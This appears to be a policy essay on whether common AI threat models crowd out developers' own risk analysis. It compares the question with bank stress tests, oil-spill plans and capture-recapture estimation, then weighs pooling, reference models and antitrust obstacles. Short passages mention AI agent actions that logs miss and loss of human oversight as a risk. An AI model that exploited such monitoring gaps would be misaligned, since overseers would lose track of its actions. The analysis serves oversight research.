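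Disclosure might also improve banks' own analysis. Suppose a bank's model predicts a loss of $2 billion on its mortgages and the Fed's model predicts $3 billion. The bank's analysts can find out which assumption causes the difference only if the Fed's model is public, and they may discover a mistake in one of the models. But disclosure also lets the bank copy the Fed's model, and the bank's capital requirement depends on the $3 billion whatever its own model predicts. Whether the bank pays analysts to investigate probably depends on how much its managers want to know the answer for their own purposes.

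Secrecy had not made the tests hard to predict, either. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, by researchers at the US Office of Financial Research, reports a "nearly perfect linear relationship" between banks' loan-loss rates in the Fed's milder and harsher scenarios. The results covered 2015 to 2017, long before the Fed published its models. The researchers warned that such routine results could lead banks to prepare for the test and neglect more unusual risks. The finding suggests that some of the pressure Bernanke and Barr describe already existed, though it doesn't mean banks could have reconstructed the models.

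*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the changes on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that the final rules are much the same as the proposal and that Barr again cast the only vote against them. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028, it will base capital requirements on the average of two years' results. Bank groups welcomed the rules and said openness would let banks plan their capital more prudently. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, would prefer that the Fed use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions instead of setting capital requirements with them. Barr proposed a similar separation in 2025.

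As of December 2026, it is too early to know whether Barr is right about banks' own analysis. The models have been public for only about a year. The board also voted in February 2026 to leave the test-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026), so until then banks have less to gain from managing to the published models. Later evidence may be hard to get, because a copied model can produce the same figures as original work. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* allows that openness may not make banks complacent, but it points out that people outside the Fed and the banks' top management may have no way of telling.

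### The fixed model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In his September speech, Barr cites an earlier stress test that he says became formulaic and missed growing risks. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two congressionally chartered companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test, and the regulator began enforcing it in 2002. The test calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of large interest-rate changes and heavy mortgage defaults. The law based the defaults on the worst losses any sizable region had suffered, which in practice meant Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in the 1980s. The regulator published the whole model, much as the Fed has now done.

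*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines why the test gave no useful warning before the financial crisis. It identifies two main faults. The regulator never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market changed a great deal, and the model assumed too small a fall in house prices. The paper shows that each fault caused the test to greatly underestimate mortgage losses and the capital the companies needed.

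The companies' capital figures show roughly how large the model's error was. At the end of 2007, the test required Fannie Mae to hold about $25 billion of capital and Freddie Mac about $14 billion. They held about $49 billion and $41 billion, so both passed easily. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and by 2012 the Treasury had put about $187 billion into them, nearly five times the $39 billion the test had required. This comparison overstates the error, however, because some of the money covered accounting write-downs and dividends the companies owed to the Treasury.

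This is strong evidence that a fixed model can become outdated, but weak evidence that compliance displaces original analysis, because the study examines the regulator's model and not the work of the companies' own analysts. The companies may have relied on the official test and neglected their own analysis. But their managers may have had better information and taken the risks anyway because the rule allowed it. In that case, more original analysis would not have helped much.

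### Five oil-spill plans

A 2010 congressional hearing gives a clearer example of companies complying without much thought. US rules required offshore oil companies to file spill response plans. In June, less than two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a House subcommittee compared the Gulf of Mexico plans of BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell.

According to the hearing record, the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, described the contents of the five plans as 90 percent identical. Four of the plans mentioned protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Three gave a telephone number for the same expert, who had died years earlier. The companies had used the same contractor, and the federal regulator had approved the plans.

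Some of the similarity was reasonable, since the companies would have hired many of the same ships and cleanup crews after a spill and listed the same equipment. The walruses are more damning, because anyone who had thought about wildlife in the Gulf would have removed them. The text came from a shared contractor, not a government template. AI developers that hire the same consultants to write their risk reports could likewise share unexamined errors, even if no rule prescribes the content.

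The spill plans are evidence that compliance displaced original analysis only if the companies would otherwise have done their own. They clearly did their own analysis of well design, because a bad well costs a company money. Executives from Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell told the subcommittee that their companies would not have drilled the well the way BP did, though they had an obvious interest in saying so after the disaster. A spill plan earns a company nothing unless there is a spill, and the companies settled for a standard document. The requirement may not have displaced anything, since without it some of them might have had no plan at all.

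### How much analysis there is to displace

Supporters of common threat models can likewise say of AI that a requirement cannot displace analysis that doesn't exist. Developers' published frameworks give this argument some support. Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10 percent on a criterion means that the framework barely addresses the subject, 25 percent that it partly addresses it, and 50 percent that it addresses it moderately well.

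Meta scored 41 percent on risk modeling and xAI scored 31 percent, while the other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 percent. Meta's framework describes a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent. xAI's lists five steps someone might take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI. No company published the probability or severity of the harms in its risk models. Every company scored 10 percent or less on processes for finding unknown risks, the kind of analysis that compliance work would most threaten to displace.

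The next table gives scores for risk identification as a whole, which combines risk modeling, coverage of known risks, and the search for unknown risks.

| Company | Risk identification score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% |
| Anthropic | 26% |
| Meta | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Amazon | 11% |
| Microsoft | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% |

These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not what their analysts do. Stelling and colleagues did not count system cards, research papers or internal practice, so the open-ended search for harmful behavior that Anthropic described in 2022 could not raise its score. xAI, by contrast, came second on risk modeling, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results.

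The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's score covers the policy it published in May 2025, but the company issued a new version in February 2026, after the scoring had ended. SaferAI isn't neutral either, since it promotes the kind of risk management it scores, and it helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies.

So the reply is probably right about some companies and wrong about others. A company with almost no threat modeling has little to lose from a requirement. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both described mild versions of the 2026 break-ins in earlier system cards, which suggests that their staff noticed and recorded problems without a common list to guide them. A requirement could displace more original analysis at companies like these than elsewhere.

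In the illustration with five developers and 100 hard pathways, gains at some companies could offset losses at others. Suppose only two of the five look for hard pathways, and each finds any given one 10 percent of the time. Together they miss 81 of the 100. A common threat model might distract those two, so that each finds a given hard pathway only 5 percent of the time, but it might also prompt the other three to start searching, each with the same 5 percent chance.

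| Effect of the common threat model | Hard pathways that all five miss |
|---|---|
| No effect | 81 |
| The two searchers become half as effective | 90 |
| The other three begin to search | 69 |
| Both | 77 |

If both things happen, the industry finds slightly more hard pathways than before, even though its two best teams have become half as effective. The three newcomers would need a 3.5 percent chance each to make up for the loss. But if the newcomers fill in the common model and never learn to search, the industry is worse off. The numbers are invented, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone learns to search because of a requirement.

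### Requirements that build capacity

US banks offer some evidence that a requirement can build capacity. During the financial crisis, according to Barr's September speech, large banks often could not credibly answer questions about their exposure to mortgages. From 2011, the Fed assessed how each large bank planned its capital, and each bank had to use its own models to project its income under a stress scenario. The Fed could object to poor planning and restrict payments to shareholders, even if the bank had enough capital to pass the numerical test. In March 2013, the Fed rejected the capital plans of Ally and BB&T and found weaknesses in those of JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, according to American Banker.

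Barr says large banks have since become better at measuring and managing their own risks, and that the stress test contributed directly. He is not a neutral witness, since he was at the Treasury when the government ran the first test in 2009 and later became the Fed's vice chair for supervision. Banks also had other reasons to improve after nearly collapsing. But his explanation is believable because the Fed assessed the banks' own work and could impose a penalty they cared about.

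The Fed therefore required large banks to have enough capital to survive the losses its model predicted and to show that they could analyze risk themselves. Barr's fear of a monoculture is mostly about the first requirement, and the second is a likely reason for the improvement he describes. But the second requirement has weakened. The 2019 reforms reduced the number of banks that must run their own tests, and in 2020 the Fed gave up its power to object to a capital plan because of poor planning and made its assessment of banks' planning part of its ordinary examinations. If banks' own analysis declines over the next few years, it will be difficult to tell whether publishing the Fed's models or these earlier changes caused the decline.

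An AI rule that asked only for a completed list of pathways would resemble the first requirement. The European code is closer to the second, because signatories must write their own pathways and search for risks beyond the four specified ones. Whether the code builds skill will depend partly on how closely the AI Office examines the quality of the analysis. If the office checked only for the right headings, it would probably get something like the oil companies' spill plans.

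A minimum standard could improve most frameworks considerably just by spreading provisions that the better ones already contain. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 47 percent on risk identification, nearly three times the median. But copying would barely improve the search for unknown risks, because no framework contains much on it. A rule could require companies to do this search, but someone would first have to work out how to do it well.

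### What would show crowding out in AI

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test part of the argument. Researchers could give teams of analysts the same description of an AI system and the same number of hours. Half the teams, chosen at random, would complete a common threat model and then list any other pathways. The rest would list pathways starting from a blank page. Reviewers who did not know which team had written which list would count the realistic pathways that the common model omits. If the teams that used the common model found fewer of these, the model would have displaced some original analysis.

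Such an experiment would measure the effects of lost time and of reading someone else's list first, but not the effects of managers reassigning staff or analysts losing their skills over several years. To study those, researchers would need companies' records of how many people work on threat modeling, how many hours they spend on required documents, and how many pathways they find that no rule required them to examine.

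To estimate a new rule's effect, researchers would need to compare how those records change at companies the rule covers and at companies it does not, because companies also change for other reasons. Suppose covered companies go from an average of 12 pathways of their own to 7, while other companies go from 12 to 11. The rule would then be responsible for a loss of about 4 pathways per company. Few companies are suitable for this comparison, since even Meta, which did not sign the European code, has to comply with the AI Act and California's law.

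Researchers could also check for shared wording, as the House subcommittee did with the spill plans. This would be easy with published reports, but would show only that the reports are alike. To show that compliance had displaced original analysis, researchers would need older documents in which the same companies had done more of their own analysis.

No study seems to have measured whether compliance displaces original analysis at AI developers, and it may be too soon for one. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers for about four months. No common threat model is detailed enough to replace much of a company's own work, so any displacement so far would have come from compliance paperwork.

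The indirect evidence is slight. If compliance were displacing original work, companies might let their voluntary policies shrink to only what the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept theirs alongside the documents they write for regulators, and Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's voluntary policy more comprehensive than its compliance framework.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, which might look like crowding out. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version, from August 2025, left out. But xAI seems more likely to have removed them to avoid an awkward result than because its analysts were too busy with compliance, since Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

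## Ways to combine a common model with independent analysis

A regulator who fears that compliance will displace original analysis can still keep the common threat model. Developers can share some layers of the model and write the rest themselves, or do all the work separately and share it afterwards. Most of these arrangements can fail unnoticed, because a company that has stopped doing its own analysis can still file a complete report.

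### Common forms, minimum lists and departures

Developers can share a format and fill it in independently. Each answers the same questions about the attacker, the steps the AI helps with and the test, but chooses its own pathways and numbers. This saves overseers time, and developers don't copy each other's omissions by using the same form. However, the results are comparable only where developers happen to make the same assumptions. The format can also create a blind spot. If the form starts with a question about the attacker, few companies will use it to describe harm that an AI system causes without an attacker.

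In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI. This is a reason to standardize forms before lists of pathways, because a badly chosen heading in a form does less damage than a pathway missing from a list. They also warn that uncoordinated efforts may duplicate work and leave people unsure which advice applies, so leaving the content unstandardized has drawbacks too.

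A more demanding arrangement combines a common minimum list with a duty to search for other pathways. No developer can omit a pathway that experts already know, and results for the listed pathways are comparable if developers also use the same tests. The duty to search makes clear to companies that the list is incomplete, but it is hard to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a developer tested for the hospital attack by email, but cannot easily tell whether a developer that reports no new pathways searched for any.

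To make the search easier to check, a regulator could ask who searched, for how long, where they started, and which ideas they rejected. A team that searched seriously will have some rejected ideas to report, but a company could have a language model invent a few, so someone would have to question the analysts. A regulator could also require developers to spend a fifth of their threat modeling time on unlisted pathways. That would stop managers from reassigning the analysts, but hours are a poor measure of quality.

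A third option lets a developer depart from the common model if it publishes its reasons. Suppose the common model assumes 200 attempted attacks on hospitals a year, but a developer estimates 600 from its monitoring of suspicious accounts. The developer uses 600 and explains why. This guards against outdated or mistaken assumptions, because if four of five developers depart from the same figure, it probably needs changing.

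Letting developers depart from a common assumption can fail in two ways. They might depart only when it makes their models look safer, as German banks' default estimates suggest they would. Or they might never depart, because explaining a departure takes time and attracts questions. The regulator can limit the first problem by asking for both results. A developer that prefers to assume 120 attempts would report $200 million of damage under the common assumption and $120 million under its own. Readers could then use the first figure to compare companies and debate the second.

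### Separate analysis first, pooling afterwards

Developers could also write their threat models separately, deposit them with a trusted third party by a fixed date, and only then receive the combined list. In the earlier illustration, pooling after separate work cut the share of pathways each developer missed from 18 percent to 5.9 percent. Developers all end up with the same list, so they can run the same tests and compare results.

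The third party might be a government institute or a nonprofit. It would merge duplicates and remove pathways that could not work, but it should keep a workable pathway even if only one company thought of it. The deposit date is essential because companies that see one another's drafts may drop unusual ideas or stop looking once the list seems long enough.

The arrangement works best the first time, because a year later all the analysts will have read the pooled list and will probably start their new lists from it. A company could keep some independence by giving the next round to staff who have not seen the list, or by asking only about abilities that AI models have gained since the last round. Pooling takes too long to repeat in the few weeks before each release, so an annual exercise is more realistic.

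### Several reference models

A regulator could commission three threat models from separate groups of experts, instead of one common model, and assign two to each developer. One developer would use models A and B, another B and C, and another A and C. Any two developers would then share at least one threat model, so an overseer could compare their results on that model. If model A omitted the route into hospitals through a software supplier and the other two included it, every developer would still examine that route. If both A and B omitted it, only the developers assigned that pair would miss it.

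The regulator should assign the models, because companies allowed to choose would tend to pick the most lenient ones. The comparisons may not produce a single ranking, since the first developer could do better than the second on model B, the second better than the third on C, and the third better than the first on A. Each developer also has to do close to twice the work, unless the models overlap a good deal.

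The main danger is that the three groups will consult the same experts and leave out the same things. In the insurance simulation, using several models brought large gains, but the models were assumed to err in different places. A regulator could make shared omissions less likely by giving the groups different starting points and keeping each group's drafts from the others.

### Outside teams with different methods

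An outside team can give a single developer a different starting point. In the hospital example, the developer's analysts might begin with what criminals want and ask how the AI could help them. An outside team could instead list every company and computer system the hospital depends on, and would find the software supplier fairly quickly. Another team could work from insurance claims or records of past attacks. The developer would still run the common tests, so its results would remain comparable with other companies'.

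Whoever hires the outside team should tell it not to read the developer's threat model until it has finished its own. The developer could then point out which of the team's ideas rest on a misunderstanding of the AI system. Without these corrections, a team with limited access might waste much of its time. In the earlier illustration, an unusual team had to find more than half of all pathways to contribute more than a second team like the developer's.

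This arrangement fails if the outside evaluators are only formally independent. An evaluator that wants more work from a developer may avoid awkward findings, and one that works for every developer may overlook the same things at each one. A regulator could choose and rotate the evaluators, though there may be too few qualified evaluators to rotate.

Under the European Commission's text of the code, a signatory must normally give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its model after release, including the version with the fewest safety measures. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, or delay their findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These provisions help evaluators disagree with a developer, but they don't require methods different from the developer's.

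### Two sets of projections for the same bank

Til Schuermann, one of the early architects of the US bank stress test, thinks the Federal Reserve relies too heavily on its own models and should also use banks' internal projections, according to the Risk.net article *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models*. He says the US regime is unusual in putting all its "stress-testing capital eggs into the supervisory model basket".

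The case for using both the Fed's model and a bank's own is that the bank knows its business better, while the Fed can see data from every bank. An error in the Fed's model now affects the capital requirements of all the banks it tests. A second projection could reveal the error, but its value depends heavily on how the Fed combines the two when, for example, the Fed projects a loss of $3 billion and the bank projects $2 billion.

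| Rule | Loss that counts | If the bank lowers its projection to $1.5 billion | If the bank raises its projection to $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's projection only | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Average of the two | $2.5 billion | $2.25 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Higher of the two | $3 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |

Averaging the two figures rewards a bank for optimism. Taking the higher figure removes that reward, but a bank that reports a risk the Fed has missed needs more capital than if it had not reported it. The Fed could avoid both problems by setting the requirement from its own figure and making the bank explain the $1 billion gap. The bank's analysis would then have no direct effect on its capital requirement, and the explanation would matter only if the Fed examined it seriously.

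A second projection also adds little if it copies the first. *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?*, a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examines whether banks change their projections to close the previous year's gap with the Fed's. An earlier post in the series found mixed evidence on whether the two sets of projections were converging overall. Copying is easier now that the Fed publishes its models in full.

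To follow Schuermann's proposal, an AI regulator would need its own estimate of each model's risk. Comparing this with the developer's estimate pathway by pathway would be more informative than comparing totals. But if the regulator borrowed its staff and threat models from the companies, both estimates would mostly be the companies' work.

### A floor under a developer's risk estimate

AI regulators could adopt a rule like the Basel floor, which limits how far a bank's modelled total can fall below the standardized one. A regulator would publish a standard method for estimating risk, and a developer could use its own method as long as its reported total was at least, say, 72.5 percent of the standard method's total. If the standard method gave $200 million a year for the hospital attack, the floor would be $145 million. A developer whose own estimate was $90 million would report $145 million,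 and one whose estimate was $300 million would report $300 million.

The floor limits how much developers gain from optimistic assumptions and still lets them report more risk than the standard method finds. It doesn't protect against a pathway that both the standard method and the developer omit. It also needs a common unit of harm, which developers don't yet have. A regulator could start by setting minimum values for only a few inputs, such as the number of attackers.

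The design of the floor affects whether developers look for new pathways. Suppose the developer with the $90 million estimate discovers the supplier route and thinks it adds $40 million.

- If the floor applies to the whole total, the developer's own estimate rises to $130 million, which is still below $145 million. Its reported figure does not change, so the discovery costs it nothing, but the figure gives readers no hint of the new danger.
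- If the floor applies only to the listed pathways and new ones go on top, the developer reports $185 million. That is more informative, but the developer would have reported $40 million less if it had never looked.

A regulator could reduce this penalty with an allowance for undiscovered pathways. Every developer might add $60 million for them, or only $20 million if outside reviewers judged its search to be thorough. The developer that found the supplier route would then report $205 million (145 + 40 + 20), the same as a developer that had not searched (145 + 60). A developer that searched thoroughly and found less than $40 million of new risk would report less than that. The allowances would be guesses, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that undiscovered pathways carry no risk.

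### Estimating what everyone has missed

Ideally, the regulator would base such an allowance on an estimate of how many pathways remain undiscovered. Capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, can produce this estimate from the overlap between two lists of pathways.

If one team lists 20 pathways, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, then the second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all pathways, its 15 must come from a total of 25:

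estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different pathways, so the estimate is that both have missed two.

The calculation assumes that the second team was no more likely to find a pathway the first team found than one the first team missed. This assumption is usually false in threat modeling, because some pathways are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 pathways, 15 of which neither team can find. The first team finds 80 percent of the other 25, and the second finds 60 percent. The lists again contain 20 and 15 pathways with 12 in common, and the estimate is again 25. Since the teams have found 23 pathways between them, they would conclude that they missed two, but they actually missed 17.

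The size of the error depends on the same covariance that makes separately written programs fail together. If N is the true number of pathways, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each team finds a given pathway, the estimate will be close to:

N ÷ (1 + Cov(p₁, p₂) ÷ (E[p₁] × E[p₂]))

In the example, the teams find 50 and 37.5 percent of all pathways on average, and the covariance is 0.1125. The estimate is therefore 40 ÷ (1 + 0.1125 ÷ 0.1875) = 40 ÷ 1.6 = 25. The estimate is too low whenever pathways that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other.

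When two teams start from the same list, the overlap it creates doesn't help them estimate how many pathways they have both missed. Suppose both copy a published list of 12 pathways, then the first team adds eight of its own and the second adds three different ones. The teams again have 20 and 15 pathways, with 12 in common, so the formula gives a total of 25. But all 12 matches were copied, and the lack of overlap among the pathways the teams found themselves suggests that many more remain. If both teams had added nothing to the list, the formula would give an estimate of zero missing pathways, however many there were.

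Very different teams can cause the opposite error. If one team specializes in email attacks and the other in suppliers, they will share few pathways even if they have found nearly all of them. With an overlap of six instead of 12, the estimated total would double to 50. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher counted the citations in a body of mathematics by label and by name. An author needs only one of the two to cite a result, so the lists overlapped too little and the estimate was too high. A regulator that tells outside teams to use different methods should therefore expect the formula to be less reliable.

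### How well the method has worked

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* says that capture-recapture was introduced to software inspection in 1992. Several people read the same document separately and list its defects, and the team uses the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defects remain. If the estimate is high, the team inspects the document again.

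Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on documents whose defects were already known. NASA professionals had inspected four documents, each in two versions, including a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 defects and a 16-page parking garage specification with 27. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the actual number of defects.

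The estimates were usually too low. No version of the method was accurate enough to use with two or three inspectors, but with four or more, the best versions had a median error of 5 to 16 percent. These versions allow for some defects being harder to find than others, which corrects part of the problem with hard pathways. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that the method underestimates, and improved it with a correction based on experience.

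A 10 percent error in the estimated total can mean a much larger percentage error in the number of defects not yet found. If a document has 30 defects and the inspectors have found 25, an estimate of 27 is only 10 percent too low, but it implies that two defects remain when five do.

Threat modelers would probably do worse than software inspectors. Inspectors search a short document that does not change, while new harm pathways appear as AI models improve. It is also harder to decide whether two teams have described the same pathway. Counting 13 matches instead of 12 would lower the estimated number of missing pathways from two to about one, and counting 11 would raise it to about three.

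A recent application to AI shows how misleading the results can be. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used the method to count AI agents' actions that several incomplete logs had all missed. In a live test, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in simulations where the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that another record couldn't see, the interval contained the true number only 19 percent of the time. The intervals were barely wider, so the output didn't reveal the problem. In another simulation, matching actions by their effects instead of by exact identifiers reduced the success rate from about 95 to 40 percent.

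Another way to test a search is to plant known answers. Briand and colleagues describe an early proposal to add artificial defects to a program and see how many the testers find. A regulator could similarly leave ten known pathways off its published list. If a developer found half of them and eight others that were new to the regulator, the regulator would estimate that there are 16 pathways it didn't know about. This is probably too low because, as critics said at the time, planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones. The exercise is more useful as a check on effort, since a team that found none of the ten probably didn't look very hard.

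A related method estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in ordinary use. The classic version, Good-Turing, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of test sessions. If eight kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is roughly 0.8 percent. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the limit is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, their limits were tighter than those from simple versions of Good-Turing.

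The method works only for failures that sampled use can reveal. Test sessions based on ordinary requests are unlikely to include a group planning a biological attack, and attackers change their behavior after release. A low limit on the failure rate can also allow many failures. If the limit is 0.1 percent per session and people start a million sessions a day, an average of up to 1,000 sessions a day could contain a failure that nobody saw in testing.

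Capture-recapture is therefore better at showing that a common threat model is missing pathways than at showing that it is complete. If five developers deposited separate lists and the overlap suggested that many pathways were missing, they would have good reason to keep searching, after checking that the lists didn't differ just because they had divided up the work. If the estimated number of missing pathways was close to zero, they still should not conclude that they had found everything.

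### Obstacles to pooling

A pooled list could be dangerous because it would put several companies' best ideas for causing harm in one place. Developers could submit short descriptions and leave the details with a government institute that has secure facilities. They would not have to reveal whether their own models were vulnerable. But short descriptions are harder to match. Two teams might both write "entry through a supplier" when one means a supplier of billing software and the other means a maker of infusion pumps. A reviewer who merged the two entries would lose a pathway and make the capture-recapture estimate too low.

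Competition law is another obstacle, at least as companies see it. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that legal uncertainty can deter safety work even if courts would allow it. In December 2024, the two US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. ProMarket reports that they asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still revising the guidelines in July. A company can ask an agency about a specific plan, but according to Just Security, an answer often takes months. That is too slow for an emergency but might be acceptable for an annual exchange of threat models.

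The loudest dispute is about a different kind of cooperation, a coordinated slowdown in AI development. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them do this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

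Sharing a list of pathways should be easier to defend legally than a joint slowdown, because it does not limit what any company sells. Common thresholds for action are riskier. If competitors agree to hold back any model that reaches a certain score, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect both kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information about certain AI security risks if they acted in good faith and almost solely for that purpose, which they would have to prove if someone sued. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. The covered risks include chemical, biological and cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human oversight.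 Harmful manipulation is not on the list, so a pooled threat model that included it might be only partly protected.

Even if pooling is legal and safe, companies may prefer to let others do the work. Suppose a thorough search costs one developer $3 million and cuts expected losses by $1 million for each of five developers, including the one that pays. The search is worth $5 million to the group but only $1 million to the developer that pays. Rivals do share information when each of them gains directly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect competitors that copy their models.

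The third party could give the pooled list only to companies that had deposited lists of their own. Some companies would submit a few familiar pathways to get access, and reviewers could not simply reject such lists, because an honest search sometimes finds nothing new. A levy on all developers to pay for outside teams would deal with free riding more directly, but it would not maintain the skills of the companies' own analysts.

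Threat modeling is a heavier burden for small developers because much of the work does not shrink with the company. If it takes six full-time staff, that is 0.2 percent of a company with 3,000 employees and 20 percent of one with 30. The European code lets small and medium-sized signatories report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help in giving outside evaluators access. Also exempting small companies from examining pathways could leave attackers an unguarded model to use. It would be safer to reduce their paperwork and give them the pooled list and its tests for free. They may struggle to get such help from the Frontier Model Forum, which has no startups or smaller companies as members, according to Just Security.

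### What AI rules and bodies had adopted by December 2026

The European code contains parts of several arrangements, but no AI rule seems to have adopted the more ambitious ones.

| Arrangement | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|
| Common format, free content | The European code prescribes what a report must contain but supplies no form |
| Minimum list plus a duty to search | The European code requires both, but lists domains of harm, not pathways |
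| Separate analysis, then pooling | Frontier Model Forum members exchange findings, with no published requirement to write separate lists first |
| Several reference models | No known example |
| Departure with reasons | The European code allows it for many security measures, with reasons given to the AI Office |
| Floor under risk estimates | None; under the European code, each signatory chooses its own safety margin |
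| Outside teams with different methods | The European code provides for outside evaluators but does not require different methods |

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed on an information exchange, only part of which resembles a shared list of harm pathways. *FMF Information Sharing* describes the threats covered by the exchange as threats to the models themselves, so the closest match is the exchange's category of capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

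The European code goes a little further toward joint estimates by letting signatories use forecasts made with other providers when they predict how soon their models will reach the next risk tier. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may also show that it complies with the AI Act without following the code, which gives companies broad permission to depart from the common approach.

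It is harder to say what the United States has adopted. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the White House shared draft standards for AI models with the leading developers in July 2026 but had not published them by the end of the month.

The AI Office could pool separate analyses without a new rule. It receives every signatory's full report, and when signatories list possible risks, they must consider relevant information the office sends them. It could collect pathways that only one company had found and pass them on to the rest, as far as confidentiality allows. The code does not require this, and the reports are not fully independent, since companies read one another's published summaries. But the companies would at least have written their own scenarios before the office combined them.
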